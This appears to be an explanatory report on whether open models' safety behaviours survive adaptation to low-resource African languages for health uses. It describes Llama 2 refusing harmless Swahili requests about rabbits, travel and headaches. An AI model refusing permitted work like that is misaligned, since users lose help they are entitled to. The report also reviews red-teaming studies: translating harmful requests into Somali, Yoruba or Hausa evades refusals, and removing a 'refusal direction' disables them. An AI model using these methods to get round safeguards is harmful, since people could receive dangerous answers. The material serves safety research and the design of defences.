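# Do Safety Behaviors Survive When Open Models Are Adapted to Low-Resource Languages?

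## Open models, low-resource languages and the safety behaviors at stake

An open-weight model, or open model, is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Since 2023, developers have been retraining these models on Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and other African languages, often for health advice. The companies that release the models usually train them first, mostly in English, to refuse harmful requests and respond carefully to risky ones. These behaviors may not carry over to the retrained model in its new language.

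A woman in her eighth month of pregnancy who lives hours from a hospital might text a clinic's number, in Swahili or Hausa, about a headache that will not go away. If no nurse is free, a small adapted model might reply. Similar services exist. In 2024, the news site Context reported that Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan health organization, was preparing a Swahili model for PROMPTS, its text-message service for expectant mothers. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director of technology, told Context that many of these women "can't just do a Google search" and that the aim was about 85% accuracy to start with.

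Such services respond to a severe shortage of doctors. Nigeria's minister of state for health said in a 2026 speech that the country had about four doctors per 10,000 people, against a World Health Organization minimum of 10 (First Daily, *Nigeria Faces Deepening Health Workforce Crisis as Medical Professionals Emigrate*, 2026). The true ratio may be lower, since Nigeria Health Watch gives 2.9 per 10,000, or one doctor for every 3,474 people, along with 993 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births (allAfrica, *Strengthening Nigeria's Health Workforce to Prevent Maternal and Child Deaths*, 2026). BusinessDay reports that the northern states, where Hausa is the main language, have 28% of the country's medical professionals, while the southern states have 62%.

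Far stronger models than the ones in this story are available, but they run in someone else's data center, charge for use and need a working connection. Crane AI Labs, which builds Swahili models, wanted one that would work on low-power, offline devices. It settled on Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters, as Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* recounts. Eight billion parameters is already a lot in this setting: Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Lugha-Llama*, concede that their model of that size costs too much to run on most consumer hardware. Privacy pulls the same way, since a clinic that runs the model on its own machine need not send its patients' questions to an outside AI company. (With text messages the model sits on the service's server, not on the phone, and the phone company still carries the text.)

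### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labeled datasets, regardless of how many people speak it. The usual classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabeled text and how many labeled datasets they have. The paper counts Wikipedia pages to measure unlabeled text and entries in two large research catalogs to measure labeled datasets.

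| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labeled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Fijian |
| 2 | Some text, a small set of labeled data | 19 | 300 million | Swahili, Amharic, Zulu |
| 3 | Much text, too little labeled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
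| 4 | Very much text, a fair amount of labeled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Vietnamese |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Numbers of speakers explain little of this. Joshi and colleagues compare two official national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers; the first had 2 million Wikipedia articles and the second 5,500. The scale is only a rough guide, because it dates from 2020 and counts every dataset as one unit whatever its size, but the imbalance has lasted. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a web collection that developers use to train multilingual models. Even though FineWeb2 leaves out English, African languages make up less than 0.5% of its documents, compared with 13.3% for Russian.

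### From a released model to an adapted one

Adaptation is any change to a released model to suit a language or a task. It can be as light as a new prompt or added documents. The heavier kinds change the model's parameters and usually follow a particular order.

The first step is continued pretraining. A language model initially learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text, and continued pretraining extends this training to text in the new language. Buzaaba and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained on 15 trillion tokens, 8% of them non-English. They trained it on 10 billion more tokens from a collection covering 16 African languages and four widely used ones. On AfriMMLU, a translated multiple-choice knowledge test, the average score in low-resource African languages rose from 30.0% to 33.2%. It reached 34.3% when English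 educational text replaced part of the African data. These scores are an improvement but still low, since guessing among the four options for each question would give 25%.

Princeton University's *Lugha-Llama*, the team's plainer account, explains that the English text was included to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Refusing harmful requests is also a learned skill, and nothing in the method rules out losing it too.

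Jacaranda Health used a similar approach with a different model, Meta's Llama 2. Its *Model Card for UlizaLlama* describes a version with a new vocabulary of 20,000 Swahili tokens and further training on about 321.5 million tokens of Swahili.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on pairs of requests and good responses. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of a released model on a smaller, chosen dataset. N-ATLaS, which Awarri Technologies built with Nigeria's federal government, is a large example. According to its model card, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the developers tuned Llama-3 8B on some 392 million tokens, made up of about 318,000 samples in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. They produced part of this data by running existing datasets through Google Translate and OpenAI's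 GPT models, and people checked and cleaned the results.

Whether an adapted model inherits safety training depends on which version of the base model (the released model it starts from) the developer picks. Google publishes Gemma 2 2B in two versions, one only pretrained and one also tuned to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Sartify's *Pawa-Gemma-Swahili-2B* (2025) starts from the pretrained version, as its README, *PAWA*, shows. Sartify then applied instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Eyembe's *Gemma2-2B-Swahili-IT* starts from the tuned version and was trained further on 67,017 Swahili instruction pairs. The two Swahili models are nearly the same size, but only Eyembe's started with refusal training from Google that adaptation could weaken. Pawa-Gemma's refusals, if any, come mainly from Sartify's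 own data. Awarri gives the base of N-ATLaS only as "Llama-3 8B", so it is unclear whether N-ATLaS began with any safety training.

Eyembe used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and so did Jacaranda. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it because retraining every parameter of a large model takes a great deal of memory and yields a full-sized copy for each task. A model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

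$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction, and dividing $\alpha$ by the rank $r$ lets developers change the rank without retuning everything else. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is initially zero and the model behaves exactly like its base. The model's behavior then changes as training updates $A$ and $B$.

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the width of N-ATLaS, the two thin matrices at rank 8 have 65,536 entries between them, or 0.4% of the full matrix's roughly 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Making such a small change to a frozen model does not guarantee that its safety training survives. The frozen numbers stay as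 they were, but the correction is added to the output of every layer that has one, and researchers have measured refusals weakening after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data.

The developer can release the correction separately. For example, *qwen35 27b afri health qa lora*, an adapter for health questions in African languages, works only when the user downloads the Qwen3.5-27B model and attaches the adapter to it. The developer can instead merge the correction into the model by adding the scaled product $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$ once and saving the sum as an ordinary model, as Jacaranda did with UlizaLlama. Merging makes the model simpler to run and no slower, but a person who downloads only the merged file cannot switch the correction off to see what it changed.

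The last step is quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. Eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 4 to 5 gigabytes at around 4 bits. The software rounds each value to one of a few levels and stores a scale factor for each small block of values. Someone other than the developer often does this. For example, *N-ATLaS-GGUF*, uploaded by aashish1904 to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is a compressed version of N-ATLaS for local use, and the site lists six quantized versions in all. Rounding slightly alters the whole network, so the results of a safety test on the full-precision model may not fully apply to the quantized one.

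The main adapted models for African languages differ in how many of these steps they went through.

| Model | Developer | Base | Languages | Parameter changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS | Awarri Technologies | Llama-3 8B | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, English | Instruction tuning |
| Pawa-Gemma | Sartify | Gemma 2 2B, not instruction-tuned | Swahili, English | Instruction tuning, DPO |
| UlizaLlama | Jacaranda Health | Llama 2 7B | Swahili, English | Continued pretraining, instruction tuning with LoRA, merging |
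| Lugha-Llama | Buzaaba and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 African languages | Continued pretraining |
| Gemma2-2B-Swahili-IT | Eyembe | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Swahili | Instruction tuning with LoRA |

Jacaranda has since extended UlizaLlama to Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu (*Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages*). McGill-NLP made *AfriqueLlama-8B* (2026) by continuing to pretrain Llama 3.1 on about 26 billion tokens to adapt it to 20 African languages.

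### Refusal, doubt and emergencies

For the woman with the headache, a model's "safety" is at least three properties, though people speak of it as one. A model can have any one of them without the others.

The first safety behavior is refusing harmful requests, such as a request for help in poisoning someone. Jacaranda's model card compares UlizaLlama's answers to three harmless Swahili prompts with Llama 2's, and Llama 2 refuses all three, in English. It treats a request for a story about a rabbit as an ethnic slur, and a question about places to visit in Kenya as related to drug trafficking. Asked what causes headaches, it declines to use offensive language. Nobody had retrained Llama 2, so only the language had changed. It still refused requests in Swahili, but it didn't understand them well enough to refuse only the harmful ones. A count of refusals alone would have made it look very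 safe. Jacaranda chose the examples to show off its own model, so they don't show how often this happened.

The second behavior is expressing more doubt when the model is more likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence suggests, so one that is often wrong in Hausa should sound less sure in Hausa. In its reply about Kenya, UlizaLlama lists ten places without hesitation, including Mount Kilimanjaro and Olduvai, which are both in Tanzania, and ends with "Coffee Coffee Coffee Farms". A traveler would spot that last error, but a wrong drug dose in equally fluent Swahili would be much harder to spot. Refusal training would not prevent it, because the question is harmless.

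Recognizing emergencies is a separate safety behavior. UlizaLlama answers the headache question sensibly, listing causes from stress to stroke and advising the user to see a health professional if the pain persists or gets worse. But a severe headache late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure that needs care the same day. Pregnancy isn't part of the prompt on the card, so we can't tell whether the model would have made the connection. Telling everyone to see a doctor is also not enough when the doctor is hours away, because the advice needs to be more urgent for a hemorrhage than for a cold.

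Developers train refusal more directly than any other safety behavior. People write harmful requests and the refusals they want, and the developer tunes the model to make such refusals likely. Then people, or another model, compare pairs of answers to the same request, and further training makes the model favor the preferred answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons without a separate scoring model. With enough examples, the model also refuses harmful requests that were not in its training data.

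Most of those examples are in English. Azime and colleagues note that safety research has concentrated on English and that popular models learn mainly from English text. Writing examples in another language requires fluent speakers who can recognize dangerous requests in it, including those that use slang or euphemism, and these people are expensive to find and pay. Developers therefore rely on safety training in English carrying over to other languages, which can only work to the extent that the model understands them. Azime and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B, a fairly large open model, averages 79.5 in English and 52.6 across 14 African languages on the same seven tasks.

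Adaptation could close this gap by adding refusals in Hausa or Yoruba to the training data. Awarri's model card suggests that this step is easy to omit. The developers filtered toxic content from their data, which is a reasonable precaution but may also remove the requests a model needs to see to learn to refuse them. They list RLHF as future work. Their human raters scored fluency, accuracy and bias, among other things, but the card lists no tests of refusals, stated confidence or emergencies. Jacaranda, according to its model card, leaves safety testing to whoever deploys the model.

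## How refusals change when the request is in a low-resource language

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, got harmful answers from GPT-4 nearly half the time when they put dangerous requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and less than 1% of the time in English. In measurements from 2026, small open models of the kind developers adapt for African languages also refused far less in low-resource languages. When they didn't refuse, though, they often produced nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

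Most of these measurements use paired prompts. A researcher takes a harmful request in English, has a fluent speaker write or check a version in a second language, and gives both to the same model with the same settings. Any difference in the answers then comes from the language or from a flaw in the translation. Pairing also makes a small test more informative, because the statistics depend only on the requests the model refuses in one language but not the other. The researchers did not train the models further, and they asked about matters such as fraud, violence and hate speech, so their results don't show how the models handle medical advice.

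### Four open models in Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave 100 such pairs in English and Somali to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model also received an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the LLM judge (a model that grades another model's answers), sorted the answers into refused, complied and unclear. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labeled the 34 answers that the judge declined to grade.

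| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Gap in points (95% interval) | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 93 (88 to 98) | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 78 (68 to 87) | 17% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 71 (61 to 80) | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 40 (31 to 50) | 0% | 10% | 30% |

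Chance can't explain gaps this large. Llama refused 93 requests in English but not in Somali, and none in Somali alone. But the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, rose by no more than 12 percentage points for any model, and Aya's fell. The models mostly replaced the missing refusals with text in the wrong language, repetition or answers to a different question. Dahir read the 30 answers to Somali requests that counted as compliance and found that only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali. Gemma wrote all nine, even though it had the smallest refusal gap.

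Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests to test whether they could hold a conversation in Somali. Gemma answered helpfully 32% of the time, Llama and Aya 2% each, and Qwen never. For the last three, the loss of refusals is therefore hard to distinguish from a general loss of language ability. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. Different graders scored the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but Aya's Somali refusals seem to have had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

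Tokenization may be part of the problem. The models split a Somali word into 2.2 to 2.5 tokens on average, compared with about 1.1 for an English word. Gemma splits Somali words the least and refuses the most, which is consistent with this explanation, but Aya refuses the least even though it splits Somali words less than every model except Gemma.

The study has some weaknesses. One person checked the translations, labeled the hard cases and validated the judge. Three of the four models were quantized to around 4 bits, which may degrade their Somali more than their English and widen the gap, though many people who run these models on a laptop use them in that form.

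### Refusal Centroid Drift in four Nigerian languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model from Google. The benchmark (its name stands for Linguistic Safety Robustness) has 14 harmful requests per language and a metric called Refusal Centroid Drift, or RCD. With $R_{EN}$ as the refusal rate in English and $R_L$ as the rate in language $L$,

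$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{EN}}$$

An RCD of 0 means that the model refuses as often as in English, and an RCD of 1 means that it never refuses. However, the published values are the English refusal rate minus the rate in the other language, so they are a little lower than the formula would give.

| Language | Refusal rate (approximate) | RCD as published | RCD by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
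| English | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

RCD uses only counts of refusals, although "centroid" suggests a measurement inside the model. Fourteen requests is also a very small sample. If Gemini refused 5 of 14 in Igala, the 95% interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 16% to 61%. For 8 of 14 in Yoruba, it runs from about 33% to 79%. The order of the four languages could therefore be due to chance, although Faruna reads it as evidence that refusals weaken as training data gets scarcer.

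The design also changes the framing of the requests along with the language. The English requests are blunt, while the local ones put the same intent in a story or a cultural setting, which may explain some of the drop. Faruna's software also counts a response as a refusal only if it contains certain English phrases or is shorter than 20 words, so a longer refusal written entirely in Hausa would count as compliance. Faruna does document a harmful answer in each of the four languages, and Gemini gave none of these in response to the English versions. The failures are therefore real, but the benchmark doesn't show how much of the drop is due to language.

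### When a model doesn't understand the request

In the third study, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests for a Nigerian setting. They put them to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language graded a sample of 120 answers for each model and language, judging separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

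| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

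Qwen3 had the lowest share of harmful answers in Yoruba, at 1%, because it rarely understood the requests. It understood only 8% of them and refused 1%. Llama 3.1 8B also gave few harmful answers for this reason, and sometimes just repeated the request over and over. Gemini's share of harmful answers was higher, at 6%, but it understood 92% of the requests and refused more than half, so its low share is a sign of safety, unlike Qwen3's.

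By contrast, GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba requests, but its refusals fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its harmful answers more than doubled.

Overall, the share of harmful answers rose in Yoruba for two of the six models and in Pidgin for four. Anyanwu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 120 answers in each cell, differences under about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. That applies to GPT-4o mini's rise in Pidgin and both of Gemini's small declines.

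The comprehension scores also need some care. Graders marked GPT-4o mini as understanding only 50% of the English requests, which is hard to believe of a model that works well in English. It refused 47% of them, so the graders probably marked many refusals as failures to understand. Llama 3.1 8B was scored as giving harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understanding only 8%, so at least some answers counted as harmful without showing any comprehension, perhaps because they repeated a hateful request.

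This also explains an apparent contradiction between studies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that the same Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. They translated each answer into English and had a classifier label it as refusal or compliance. With only those two labels, a nonsensical answer tends to be counted as compliance. The two studies also used different requests, but their findings are compatible. Llama almost never refuses in Yoruba, and it seldom gives a harmful answer that a Yoruba speaker could use.

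Both models understood more requests in Pidgin than in Yoruba, and they also gave more harmful answers. Qwen3 understood 8% of the requests in Yoruba and 87% in Pidgin, and its harmful answers rose from 1% to 28%. For Llama 3.1 8B, comprehension rose from 8% to 50% and harmful answers from 11% to 46%. Some refusals returned too, with Qwen3 refusing 27% of the Pidgin requests and Llama 8%. These results compare two languages and don't show what happens when a model is trained further in one of them. But further training in Yoruba could plausibly have a similar effect, with a model giving more harmful answers as it learns to understand the requests.

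### The refusal direction

Incomprehension can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o mini understood so much and refused so little. The best-developed account of the rest looks inside the model. As a language model reads a request, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

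$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is the "refusal direction". When the researchers removed it from the activations, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. So $r$ affects whether the model refuses and isn't just correlated with refusal. Roughly, a harmful request shifts the activations along $r$, and the model refuses if the shift is large enough.

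Wang and colleagues tested whether each language has its own refusal direction. They found that removing the English direction made refusals collapse in all 14 languages they tried. A shared mechanism could protect low-resource languages too, but the activations for harmful and harmless requests lay closer together in many languages than in English, which weakens the push toward refusal. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14.

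In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added three more, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table's "separation" is a silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups of points overlap and near 1 when they are far apart.

| Language | Requests not refused | Separation of harmful from harmless |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
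| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Refusals fall as the two kinds of request get harder to tell apart, except that Bashkir and Tajik swap places in the order. Adding the English direction cut non-refusal in Belarusian from about 24% to 1%, but in Bashkir and Tajik it only lowered the rate to a little over 40%. Directions that Ivanova computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect in any language, including the one they came from. The shared mechanism seems to work only for languages the model already handles fairly well.

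Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the strength of the push in four African languages. Their dataset, LoDNA, pairs literal translations of harmful questions with versions that native speakers rewrote in local terms. For each language $\ell$ they computed the shift from harmless to harmful activations, $r_\ell$, and asked how much of the English shift it contains:

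$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

For Llama in Swahili, the top of the fraction is 4.73 and the bottom 17.32, so the model keeps 27% of the English signal. A negative value means that harmful requests move the activations slightly the wrong way. These are the figures for literal translations:

| Model | Swahili | Twi | Amharic | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
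| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 5.8% | −7.4% | −1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1% | 8.6% | −1.2% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | −7.4% | 3.7% | 2.1% | −0.6% |

Eleven of the twelve model-language pairs keep less than 10%, and the exception is Llama in Swahili. Rewriting the questions in local terms changed little (Llama in Swahili went to 27.7%). Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

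Other results fit less well. Hausa keeps a weaker signal than Swahili, yet the probability of a standard refusal phrase, averaged over the models, was higher in Hausa (3.6%) than in Swahili (0.2%). A bigger problem is that Oppong and colleagues took their harmless examples from a different dataset in English than in the African languages, and the Twi ones came from a collection of translated text. The "harmful minus harmless" shift therefore also includes any difference in topic and style between the datasets. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody changed the signal to test whether refusals changed too.

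*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reaches a different conclusion with better-matched material. The researchers translated the same harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The researchers then scored each request by how far its activations lay along a direction computed from the high-resource languages.

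In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the models usually detected the harm. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Adding the direction restored many of the refusals, though it had to be added at greater strength in these languages than in English or German.

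The two studies disagree most clearly over Llama in Amharic. A retained signal of −7.4% implies that harmful requests score below harmless ones on average, whereas Aziz and colleagues found results well above chance in every language. They used a different layer and a direction pooled from ten languages, which may explain some of the disagreement. The mismatched comparison texts are a more likely cause, and they give reason to doubt the very low LoDNA percentages. The evidence strongly supports a weaker signal, but not a missing one. This matters to developers, who can hope to amplify a weak signal with few new examples but would have to teach the model a missing one.

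### Separating the causes

A single success rate for harmful requests mixes several causes. The model may be careless in any language, the request may be unusually hard to refuse, the language may be hard for every model, or this one request may have come out oddly in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the students are models and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ is

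$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first bracket is the model's ability: its general safety $\theta_j$ plus an adjustment $\delta_{jL}$ for how it does in this language. The second is the difficulty: the request's difficulty in English, $\beta_i$, plus the difficulty of the language for all models, $\gamma_L$, plus $\tau_{iL}$, whatever extra difficulty this request has in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ says how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero.

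Suppose a model's ability exceeds a request's difficulty by 1 in English, and $\alpha_i$ is 2.72, the average that Zhang and colleagues estimate. The model then responds safely 94% of the time. This rate drops to 80% if a clumsy Swahili translation sets $\tau$ to 0.5. It drops by the same amount if the translation is perfect but the model is worse in Swahili, with $\delta$ at −0.5. That one rate can't distinguish the two causes, but results across many models and requests can, because a bad translation affects one request for every model, while a model that is weak in Swahili does worse on all its Swahili requests. To keep the scale fixed, the researchers picked 40 requests that behaved similarly in all languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero.

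They fitted this to 1.9 million answers from closed models in ten languages, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but the few severe errors stood out. For instance, the Bengali translation turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up, and about 57% of the answers counted as unsafe.

The method has no term for comprehension. Zhang and colleagues treated incoherent answers as missing data, which was harmless in their study because only 0.7% of the answers were invalid or missing. For Llama in Somali, where 81% of the answers were unclear, the same rule would discard most of the data. Anyone applying the method to small open models in African languages would need to score comprehension separately, as Anyanwu and colleagues did.

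### Where the gap is large, small or reversed

Small open models refuse much less often in low-resource languages, but the size of the drop varies greatly by model. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones and Llama's from 83.5% to 32.5%, while Gemma's fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%. Gemma also did best in Somali. These models date from 2024, but many of the adapted African models come from the same Llama and Gemma families. There is less evidence on Hausa than on Yoruba or Swahili. It consists of Faruna's 14 requests to a closed model and the LoDNA measurements, with some comments from native speakers.

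The gap with English is small in most large European languages. Wang and colleagues found that Llama complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 2.4% in Spanish and 3.5% in German. But plenty of training data doesn't guarantee a small gap, because the same model complied with 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. The gap can also be small in low-resource languages, as it was for Gemini 2.0 Flash in Yoruba and Pidgin, though Anyanwu and colleagues can't say which part of Gemini's training made the difference.

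Some models give more unsafe answers in English than in other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 closed models at up to four sampling settings each. Of the 61 resulting configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including every version of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek's chat model, and two of the five Claude configurations. Each model behaves much the same across its settings, so 6 of 16 models is the fairer count. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

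The Yoruba results raise the question of whether Grok understood the requests in Bengali. The researchers had another model look for answers that showed a failure to understand the language. It found such answers to 4% of the requests in Javanese and fewer than 1% in Bengali, and excluding them changed the unsafe rates by less than one point. The researchers also read 300 answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed compliance in English but short refusals in the low-resource language. This reversal is therefore real, unlike Aya's in Somali, where compliance dropped from 17% to 4% but 91% of the answers were unclear.

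## How fine-tuning on harmless data changes refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can make it answer more harmful requests, and the size of the change depends on the language of the examples. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tuned six small open models on the same 1,000 examples in nine languages. One of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, complied with 34.5% of harmful English requests before tuning, 38.4% after tuning on English examples and 49.5% after tuning on Portuguese examples. A developer who tested only the English tuning would have seen a rise of 3.9 percentage points and missed the 15-point rise caused by the Portuguese data.

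Fine-tuning on harmless English data weakens refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests a model answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Their measurements suggest that a refusal signal still forms inside the tuned model but no longer outweighs the tendency to answer in the last layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that the parameters of Qwen3-8B moved steadily during tuning in the direction that deliberately harmful training would take them. Both explanations are based on English datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, so they don't show what happens when the data is in Hindi or Irish.

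### One dataset in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English prompts and responses patterned on Dolly, then read them to check that none touched on a safety topic. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Since the content is the same in every language, a difference between two tuned models comes from the language, the translation or chance in training.

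Hawkins and colleagues used two models from each of three families: Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). The developers had already tuned all six to follow instructions, so the models already refused some requests. The team tuned each model with LoRA in each language, using three random seeds at both one and three passes through the data, which produced 324 tuned models. They tested these, the six originals and 27 more from a check on tuning strength, for a total of 357.

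The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Google Translate produced versions in the other eight languages, and native speakers read every request and rewrote those whose meaning had changed in translation. Each tuned model answered the requests in English and in its tuning language. A translation model turned the non-English answers into English, and an automatic grader marked whether each one complied. The test measures only compliance, so it doesn't show whether a model's medical answers got better or worse.

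### What happened to refusals

Hawkins and colleagues give exact rates for the smallest model in each family and three of the tuning languages.

| Model | Tuned in | Complied, English requests: before | After | Complied, requests in tuning language: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | | |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
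| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

The table has no confidence intervals. With 440 requests, chance could explain a change of 3 or 4 points, but not one of 15.

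Gemma-3-1B lost the most refusals. Every tuning language except Irish sharply raised its compliance with harmful requests, while its compliance with harmless ones hardly changed. Qwen3-0.6B, which refused few requests before tuning, became less likely to comply with both harmful and harmless ones. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was degrading. Its 4.8% in Hindi is the lowest compliance rate in the table, but probably comes from one of the worst models in the study. Similarly, Qwen3 32B seldom gave harmful answers in Yoruba because it seldom understood the question.

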